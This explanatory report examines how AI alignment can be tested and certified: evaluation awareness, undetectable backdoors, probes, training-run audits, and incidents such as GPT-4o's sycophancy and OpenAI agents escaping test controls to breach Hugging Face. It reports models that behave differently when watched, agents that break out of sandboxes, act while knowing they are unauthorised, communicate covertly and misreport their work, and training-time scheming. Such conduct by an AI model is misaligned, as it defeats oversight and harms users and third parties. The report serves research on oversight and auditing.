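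In the first of Santos-Grueiro's two demonstrations, simulated agents crossed a grid with fatal lava tiles. Guardrails always marked the bridge during tests but appeared only half the time in use. A careful agent and an agent that takes shortcuts when guardrails are sparse failed at almost the same rate in tests, 0.009% and 0.008% of 100,000 runs each. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut-taking agent failed 48.4% of the time.

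The second demonstration used a small language model trained to output one label when its instructions announced a test and another when they didn't. It chose correctly every time on new prompts. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. The model had learned to recognise particular phrases, not tests in general. An assessor who varied the wording would have noticed something odd, so a disguise this crude is fragile, though a more capable model's might not be.

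Santos-Grueiro also proves that a model's behaviour in tests and in use can differ only as far as the model can tell the two apart. In a simplified version, suppose half of all conversations are tests, and the best possible guess at whether a conversation is a test is right 55% of the time. Any kind of misbehaviour can then be at most 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. If the best guess is right 95% of the time, the difference can reach 90 points. Assessors can therefore make a pass more informative by making tests resemble real use, though this is difficult for rare emergencies because there are few real examples to copy.

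### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Interpretability tests face their own mathematical limit. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control a model's output by slightly changing its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The program does well when the bank checks its accuracy on applications kept back for testing. But the firm could secretly sell customers a tiny change to their application, such as to the last few digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

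"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. The first is about testers who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which the altered program differs from the original. The second is about testers who can read everything, including the weights and the training data. For certain simple training methods, a trainer can plant a backdoor that even these testers cannot detect.

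Both proofs assume that the trainer plants the backdoor on purpose, that the testers cannot run searches that would take an impractically long time, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, which is a standard but unproven assumption. The result about testers who can read the weights covers two methods much simpler than those behind large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular methods.

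These results don't show that any commercial language model has such a backdoor. They also don't cover hidden objectives that arise by accident, since nobody would have used cryptography to conceal them. Auditing games are the better guide to those objectives.

Deliberate backdoors are a problem for the model-only definition, however. A model that obeys whoever holds a secret key is misaligned on that definition because of its weights, yet an assessor who has those weights may have no practical way to detect the misalignment. Defences that don't rely on finding the backdoor are limited. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly the size of the secret changes that trigger it, but a trainer who expects the noise can prepare for it. Some backdoors also survive further training.

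Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training. A trainer could prove to the client that it honestly ran the agreed method and generated the random numbers the method starts from. This is hard when the trainer supplies only computing power, and considerably harder when it also supplies the expertise, as a frontier developer does. So even someone who excludes the developer from the definition of alignment may need evidence about what the developer did.

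### What standard benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks test for less than an auditing game does. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders score 16 widely used benchmarks 0, 1 or 2 on how directly each measured eight properties, such as whether a model asks about an ambiguous request. The coders' agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on verification support, which means helping a user check an answer, for example by indicating uncertainty or giving sources. Fifteen scored 0 on letting the user steer how the model reaches its answer.

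More benchmarks of the same kind would not fill the gap, because it comes from what benchmarks score. WildBench, for example, draws on more than a million real conversations but scores only single responses. None of the eight properties that Vishwarupe and colleagues looked for concerns hidden objectives. They accept that these properties come largely from research on how people use computers, and that researchers from another tradition would have looked for different ones.

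They then tested whether the missing property varies between models by giving three models four sets of instructions, ranging from a plain chatbot prompt to an explicit request to help the user verify the answer. Coders scored 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions each model had received. The explicit request raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets of instructions, and Llama 4 Scout's average changed only slightly. An assessor who saw the instructions work on Claude could not assume they would work on another model.

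The experiment is small, with 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions. It matters for the model-only definition because it shows that a model's response to instructions is a property that tests can measure, though the standard benchmarks in the audit mostly don't.

### The audit gap

Governments have started to ask for evidence that models lack dangerous properties, including hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot provide this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same results as a model without one. They accept behavioural evidence for narrower claims, such as that a model's bias is within set limits or that it has a certain capability.

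Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" for the difference between the access to a model that a law or guideline assumes and the access that independent assessors have. They measured it by placing both on a scale from seeing only a model's outputs, through reading documents about it, to full access to its weights and beyond. They rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, got the worst rating because its claims about catastrophic capability assume access that assessors don't have. Singapore's testing scheme got the best because many of its claims are narrow enough for behavioural tests to check. The ratings involve judgement, and they checked the original text of only four of the 21.

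Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model to the voluntary arrangements under which outside groups already test models before release. A developer would supply three kinds:

- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts something about the model's behaviour from its internal activity;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones the behaviour depends on;
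- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the relevant internal structure appeared during that training.

An independent assessor would rerun each analysis in a sealed computing environment, where it could not copy the weights, and publish the outcome even if the analysis failed. The assessor or another independent body would set minimum standards in advance, such as requiring the probe to rank a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one at least 95% of the time.

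Part of the case for probes is an experiment in which they caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But when deception is rare, most alarms can still be false. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe catches about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flags about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. In the sandbagging game, a probe correctly pointed to one of the concealing models but also raised false alarms over the harmless models' odd habits.

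Seth and Sankarapu think the most serious objection to their plan is that it may replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence that looks more scientific. They reply that three independent methods are harder to fool than one, and that if a pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. They say they would change their minds if, for example, pilots showed that the three methods did no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. AuditBench gives early reason for concern because its best tools were behavioural, but it didn't test any of the three methods.

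The pilot is also limited to claims that an assessor can check on a set of examples, such as the claim that a model refuses requests for help with biological weapons. Seth and Sankarapu already consider behavioural evidence adequate for similar claims. The pilot was motivated by the claim that a model has no hidden objective, which is much harder to check this way, so even a successful pilot would leave that claim mostly unproven.

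Behavioural tests cannot prove that a model has no faults, but a pass is more reassuring when the test is highly sensitive. Passing a behavioural test with 99% sensitivity would be stronger evidence than passing a mediocre interpretability test. Neither kind of test has shown that level of sensitivity to faults that arise on their own.

### Would better interpretability reach the developer?

If researchers learned to read a model's goals directly from its weights, evaluation awareness would matter much less, because assessors would no longer rely on the model's behaviour in tests. They could also distinguish models that behaved identically in tests but had different goals. Assessors could then certify the tested version under the model-only definition, except for deliberate backdoors, but they would not have examined the developer's governance, which the institution-inclusive definition also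 requires.

Better tools might still reveal more of what the developer has already done. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to detect policies that a company has imposed on its model by comparing the model's answers with those of similar models. The method can confirm a policy that the auditor already suspects in a chosen subject area, but it cannot list every policy, and the result depends on which models the auditor picks for comparison. An interpretability tool that found policies the auditor did not already suspect would be an advance, but, as with Finke and Casper's results, the assessor would still have to work out whether the company had intended them.

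An assessor's confidence in a test of the model also depends partly on the developer's honesty. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models resemble what a malicious developer would build to fool evaluators, and that accidental faults may be easier to find. A test could therefore be less sensitive to faults in a dishonest company's models than in an honest company's. Seth and Sankarapu see a similar danger in their own proposal, since a developer could train a model to have the internal features that a probe looks for without those features controlling its behaviour.

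Comparing a model before and after safety training raises the same difficulty. The developer has to supply the earlier version, and may be reluctant to because it is commercially sensitive. The assessor then has to establish that the company trained its product from that version.

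## Cases in which the developer's conduct made the difference

Auditing games use deliberately planted faults, so they reveal little about how unplanted faults reach the public. AI companies have published accounts of several failures caused by unplanted faults, and in some of them a choice someone made inside the company was decisive. For certification, it matters whether a better test of the model would have caught the problem anyway.

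### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update, which had made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

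OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, pleases users and follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

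Before the release, OpenAI ran the combined model through sets of prepared questions, safety tests and hands-on trials by its own experts. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Results on the prepared questions were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these doubts, despite the good measurements. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

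The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model partly on this kind of feedback. The user approval that had made the model flattering could therefore also make it do well in the test.

A better model test would almost certainly have caught the problem. The sycophancy was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it after two days of monitoring, and a tester could look for it by giving the model bad plans and seeing whether it praised them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process did not test for it, although the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

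A sycophancy test would have protected users only if a bad score could stop a launch. At the time, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

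On the model-only definition, the updated GPT-4o was misaligned and the tests missed it. On the institution-inclusive definition, the decision to launch matters too. OpenAI also repaired the fault quickly, which it could do because it still controlled the product. It changed the system instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours, starting on Monday.

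### Instructions that changed overnight

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that when a user asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary, it explained the genocide claim instead.

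xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reproduces, was that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025), carrying an Associated Press report, attributes the change to an xAI employee. The company said that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

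If xAI's account is right, tests of the weights would have given the same results on 13 May and 15 May. A behavioural test of the whole product would have caught the fault immediately, because it appeared even in answers about baseball. But an employee who could skip the code review could probably have skipped the test too. The remedy is to control who can change the instructions. xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that xAI would also publish all of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Outsiders could then spot a strange instruction if the published prompt was the one in use.

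An xAI co-founder had already blamed a rogue employee for a similar change in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In July 2025, two months after the promised reforms, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI responded by removing a directive from the prompt. If xAI had approved the directive, a rule against unreviewed changes would not have stopped it. Reviewers would have needed to predict or test its effects.

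The weights may also have contributed to the July failure. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data and that the models do not precisely understand their prompts. The same directive might have done less harm in a model with different training. An assessor could measure this before release by giving a model many plausible instructions, including careless ones, and recording how badly it behaved under each. This model-level evaluation could have shown xAI that its model needed careful instructions, but not whether xAI would write them.

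### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, planning and carrying out long series of actions with software tools. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage.

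OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes faults in the models' behaviour, the safeguards around the tests, and the company's response to early warnings.

The behavioural faults included cheating to find answers, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. Some agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. OpenAI calls this misalignment, and it would also count as such on the model-only definition.

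When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that attempts to probe the limits of the testing environment had become more common as training went on, and that training had then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. OpenAI might therefore have found the problem before the security tests began if it had assessed the training run.

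The second fault was in the safeguards. OpenAI tested the models without the protections that its customers' versions have, such as the usual system instructions and automatic review of risky actions, because the tests were supposed to reveal what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. But the company also did not apply its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to these tests. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure, and found that the production instructions and software could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. The weights were the same in both conditions, so this is a large real-world example of behaviour depending on the scaffolding.

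OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, an advantage the monitors available in early July would not have had.

The third fault was in the company's response. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, so they repaired the affected system and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents had first broken into Hugging Face's servers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment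 had failed as much as security had.

A test like the one OpenAI built afterwards might have identified the model as dangerous in advance, but no test of the model could have revealed that a warning in late May had not reached the people who needed it. OpenAI has since set clearer rules for who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. OpenAI says it also paused some training and restarted its largest frontier run on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place.

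An incident on 20 September gave an early indication that, under the new arrangements, detection was much faster but the human response was slow. An agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert was in that class, they missed the target by about two hours.

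Anthropic's agents also gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, which draws on the news agency AFP. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took real, unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs during cybersecurity trials. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* adds that the institute judged the goals of some tasks difficult or impossible to reach because of how the tasks were set up. An outside body that designs the tasks can share the fault, but the institution-inclusive definition does not cover that body.

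### A promise that changed while the models stayed the same

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to Firstpost, it also required Anthropic to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outgrew its safety controls. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement.

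Replacing the policy did not change the weights or instructions of any Claude model, so no test of the models could have detected it.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- The capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
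- Governments have acted slowly on AI safety, and the political climate has shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

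The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Some commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that competitors are doing the same. The company will publish safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress towards them. It will also publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments that seem reasonable to itself.

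Whether governance got worse depends on what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. If it would have paused when the policy required it to, the revision removed a real constraint. If it would have rewritten the policy instead, the old pledge offered less protection than it seemed to, and the new text describes the company's intentions more accurately. Neither tests of Claude nor the wording of the policies can show which is true. Records of how the company handled earlier conflicts between safety and its schedule would be better evidence.

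However, model tests also played a part in the change, because good governance can depend on good tests. The old commitments relied on evaluations to show when a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic found that the evaluations often could not show this. More decisive tests would have made a pledge to pause easier to apply and harder to argue around.

A certificate issued in January 2026 with the pledge to pause as a validity condition would have lapsed within weeks because of the revision. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July. An assessor would have to check whether each one affected a condition in the certificate.

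### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests had found a problem. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, and it was less likely to give up too easily.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between having a model stay within its instructions and having it persist when a task becomes hard. The July incident was an example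 of what can happen when agents are too persistent.

Without the tests, OpenAI would have had little reason to stop the release. It could still have gone ahead, as it did with the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Its 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch may have made the difference. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI already had an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. But the company was also under unusual scrutiny after a summer of incidents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to prevent it from training new models without independent oversight. The decision is therefore better evidence that OpenAI can stop a release than that it would do so under less scrutiny.

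On the model-only definition, GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's alignment standard whether or not the company released it. The decision not to release it kept it from users but did not make it more aligned. On the institution-inclusive definition, that decision counts in the developer's favour, even though the model failed.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the base model for later versions and planned to investigate what had gone wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

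thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's summary, which says that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles in reports on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so a similar score may be less reassuring than before. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because it was less honest about its work, then released a model that had become worse in a related way. The regression may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2, or the company may have applied its standard less strictly. An outsider would need the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 and the pass mark to tell which.

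### What published cases leave out

A single well-documented case, the GPT-4o update, is enough to show that a model can do well in its developer's tests and still need replacing within days. OpenAI's account is fairly credible because the company admits it made a bad decision. xAI's account of the May incident is more convenient for the company, which blames someone who broke the rules. An outsider would need records of who changed the prompt to confirm it.

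The cases vary in how well they support a definition of alignment that includes the developer's governance. Better behavioural tests could have caught the sycophancy, and might have caught the dangerous persistence of OpenAI's agents. No model test could have detected the change to Anthropic's policy, but that change did not alter any model's behaviour on the day it took effect. It matters because of what the company may do later, which nobody has yet observed.

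These cases don't show how often developers' conduct causes failures. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and withdrew the April one, but one in five would be a poor estimate of the failure rate because the others might have had subtler faults that nobody noticed. The AI Security Institute's 10 runs in 122 come closer to a rate, about 8%, but only for cybersecurity trials in which some tasks were difficult or impossible. Agents doing ordinary office work might behave quite differently.

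Differences in disclosure also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose one company has five serious failures in a year and reports four, while another has 20 and reports two. The public record would make the second company look twice as safe, although it failed four times as often. The reported failures are also likely to be the ones that users or victims can see. Australian authorities say that an OpenAI agent gained access to a government health statistics service on 18 June 2026, and that the company told them almost three months later. Anyone counting public incidents in July would have missed it. Good decisions can go unrecorded too, because a company that abandons a model before announcing it has no reason to say so.

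Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs, the first from May, that the company missed or failed to act on before the breach. The outside analysis therefore covers the agents' behaviour during the attack much better than the company's handling of those warnings, for which the main source is OpenAI itself.

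## Auditing how a model is trained and updated

Outsiders can learn how a company handles warnings only from its staff and its records. The update process should be a good source of records, because every change to a model ought to leave a proposal, training data, test results and an approval. An auditor can check whether these are consistent.

### From proposal to release

Suppose a developer finds that its model refuses too many harmless questions about medicines, and decides to train it to answer more of them. An auditor would follow this update from the first proposal until it reached users. The auditor should also choose some updates at random, because otherwise the developer could present only the one it handled best.

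The proposal should explain what is wrong with the model, how the developer knows, and what the update must not change. In this example, the model should answer more harmless questions but still refuse to help poison someone. The proposal's date matters because a team that wrote down its goals before training can't later pick whichever measure happened to improve.

The auditor would then read samples of the training data and find out what the reward signals measure. If the rewards come from people who like direct answers, the model may learn to answer the dangerous questions too. The auditor should also examine the signals together, since each part of OpenAI's GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself.

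During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Testing several checkpoints can show roughly when a behaviour appeared, and so which data to suspect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks the rate at which its monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. An auditor could sample these flags and find out who saw each one, how long they took to respond and what they did. If the company had written down in advance when it would pause, the auditor could also count how often a run reached that point and staff continued it.

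Someone then has to approve the release. The record should name that person, list the evidence they had, and include any objections from colleagues. A record of 50 approvals and no refusals is hard to interpret, because the updates may all have been good or the approver may have had no real power to refuse.

### Whether users get the model that passed

Even a well-run approval is worth little if the company then deploys a different version. To help detect this, an assessor can record a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, which is a short string computed from the file. Changing even one weight produces a different string, so the assessor can later check whether another copy is identical. The assessor would also need hashes of the system instructions, the filters and the software that runs the model.

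It is harder to know which files the company's servers are actually using. Some processors can use a secret key built into the chip to sign a statement of what software they have loaded, a method called remote attestation. With suitable software, the statement can also cover the model's files. Outsiders could then rely less on the developer's word, although they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Such a statement could have backed up xAI's promise to publish Grok's system prompts.

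Some differences have ordinary causes. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash but may barely change the answers. Two users may also get different versions at the same time during an A/B test. A certificate therefore has to list every version in service or state which one it covers.

An assessor without access to the servers can send the same prompts to the public product and the tested model and compare the answers. This works well for large differences but poorly for rare ones. If the two versions differ on one prompt in 1,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts will miss the difference about 37% of the time.

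The auditor would also check whether the developer can return users to an earlier version, which is called rollback. Rollback requires that the developer has kept the old weights, instructions and filters together, and that staff on duty have the authority to switch. A rehearsal would show how long the switch takes. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. An old version can have problems, such as a security hole that attackers have since discovered, so the developer should test it again before relying on it.

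### Why the finished model may be too late

Training is probably the step that outsiders see least. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outside assessment of training should become a standard part of frontier AI safety. Apollo is mainly interested in post-training, when the developer uses example answers and rewards to shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text.

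Apollo's argument concerns scheming, particularly by a model that pursues fairly stable, ambitious goals across conversations. Once finished, such a model escapes detection only if two conditions hold. It must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing outrageous while its developers can watch it effectively, and people must understand its reasoning too poorly to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. If either condition fails, assessors can find solid evidence of the scheming.

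A model partway through training is less likely to meet both conditions. It may misjudge when people are watching, and it may spell out its plans in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Later training would penalise the attempts at scheming that developers noticed but could miss the others. The model might also stop writing out reasoning it had practised many times. A tendency to scheme could therefore rise in the middle of training and no longer be visible by the end, when most outside testing has traditionally happened.

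Apollo admits to being very uncertain about this, but thinks it likely that scheming is substantially easier to detect during training. It also accepts that scheming could arise in a form that nobody can detect at any stage. Nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind outside experiments, so the evidence is indirect:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what their graders seemed to want over what users asked for as reinforcement learning went on.
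- UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users.
- OpenAI's review of the main model in the Hugging Face incident found that attempts to probe the testing environment had become more common during training.

In all of these examples, a bad behaviour appeared or grew during training, so checking before the end could have been worthwhile. Apollo's argument also requires the behaviour to become hard to detect later, which these examples don't show.

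Looking early is useful even if the model isn't scheming. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before release. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so testing only before public releases would have missed it.

Developers could do all of this themselves, and Apollo says they already do some of it. Apollo favors outside assessors because, it says, developers examine training mostly to fix capability and usability problems, and their alignment teams are already rushed. The public also has little reason to believe a reassuring claim that rests on secret information. An outside assessor can read the secret material and publish only the conclusion. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in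 their adoption, but the point about credibility holds regardless of who makes it.

### Checkpoints, data and decisions

Apollo Research divides training-run assessments into checkpoint evaluations, data inspections and process reviews.

In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests intermediate versions of the model without seeing the training data. The developer can either run a fixed set of tests and return the results to the assessor or let the assessor query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because it lets the assessor follow up on odd answers, but thinks developers could try running fixed tests right away.

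A data inspection covers the example answers, simulated tasks and reward models used in training, along with records of what the model did on each task and what reward it got. Only this kind of assessment can show whether training rewarded the bad behaviour. A checkpoint that cheats on an assessor's test is a warning, but it is much worse if the model cheated on its real training tasks and scored well for it. A single bad set of examples is probably easy to fix, whereas a mild incentive spread over hundreds of tasks is not, and Apollo expects company teams to be under pressure to find the easy explanation.

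Inspecting the training data would also help find some deliberate faults. If someone had taught a model a hidden loyalty through examples, those examples would be in the data. But inspection would not find the cleverest backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

In a process review, the auditor examines what the developer did when something went wrong. Suppose a monitor finds that a model's reasoning contains plans to deceive its graders. The developer could repair the faulty task that encouraged this and restart training from an earlier checkpoint, or it could add examples of nicer-looking reasoning and continue. Either decision may be sensible, but a developer that adds nicer examples every time it sees something alarming is in effect training the model to produce reasoning that doesn't alarm anyone. Clean reasoning in the final model is then much weaker evidence of alignment.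 The auditor needs the whole list of fixes because each one can look reasonable on its own.

This kind of review comes closest to what the institution-inclusive definition requires, because it examines the decisions of people at the company. It also matters under the model-only definition, because it affects how much an assessor should trust the model's test results.

Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can limit the risk of leaks by keeping it on its own computers and restricting how much leaves. A training method is harder to protect, because it may fit into two sentences that an assessor can't forget after reading. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Developers also have little reason to give access to inexperienced assessors, who can't gain experience without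 it.

The scientific difficulties may be worse. Assessors have no model confirmed to be scheming on which to test their methods, so they can't measure how often those methods would find one. Nobody knows how much corrective training is too much, so even a complete log of a developer's fixes would not yet support a pass or a fail. The developer also writes the log, so an auditor would have to compare it with automatic records, such as those showing when staff added datasets, to notice omissions.

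### The assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI took an early step towards the first substantial trial of these ideas on 16 November 2026, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Apollo and METR will do most of the work related to training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

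Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate subversion, by which Apollo means attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring out subversion.
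- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach of designing assessments to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. The claims also depend on one another. Finding no attempts during internal use means little unless the monitoring could have found them, which is the subject of the last claim. If monitors catch 60% of attempts, the chance of missing all of five independent attempts is about 1%, but the chance of missing a single attempt is 40%. Finding no attempts under good monitoring can therefore make frequent subversion very unlikely but leave a single attempt quite possible.

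For the first claim, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour and records of interventions in training. Apollo can therefore attempt parts of all three kinds of assessment it proposed in July, at least for the models and periods the agreement covers. None of the claims concerns who approved a release, whether the released model was the tested one, or whether OpenAI could roll it back.

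METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It will be able to sample checkpoints from the run and read records of training, tests and monitoring. METR will set its own priorities within the limits of the agreement. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October.

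The largest training run is a sensible place to start if big runs produce the most capable models, but it is a poor sample of a developer's updates. METR's assessment would not cover a rewritten system prompt or a small retraining job that makes a chatbot friendlier.

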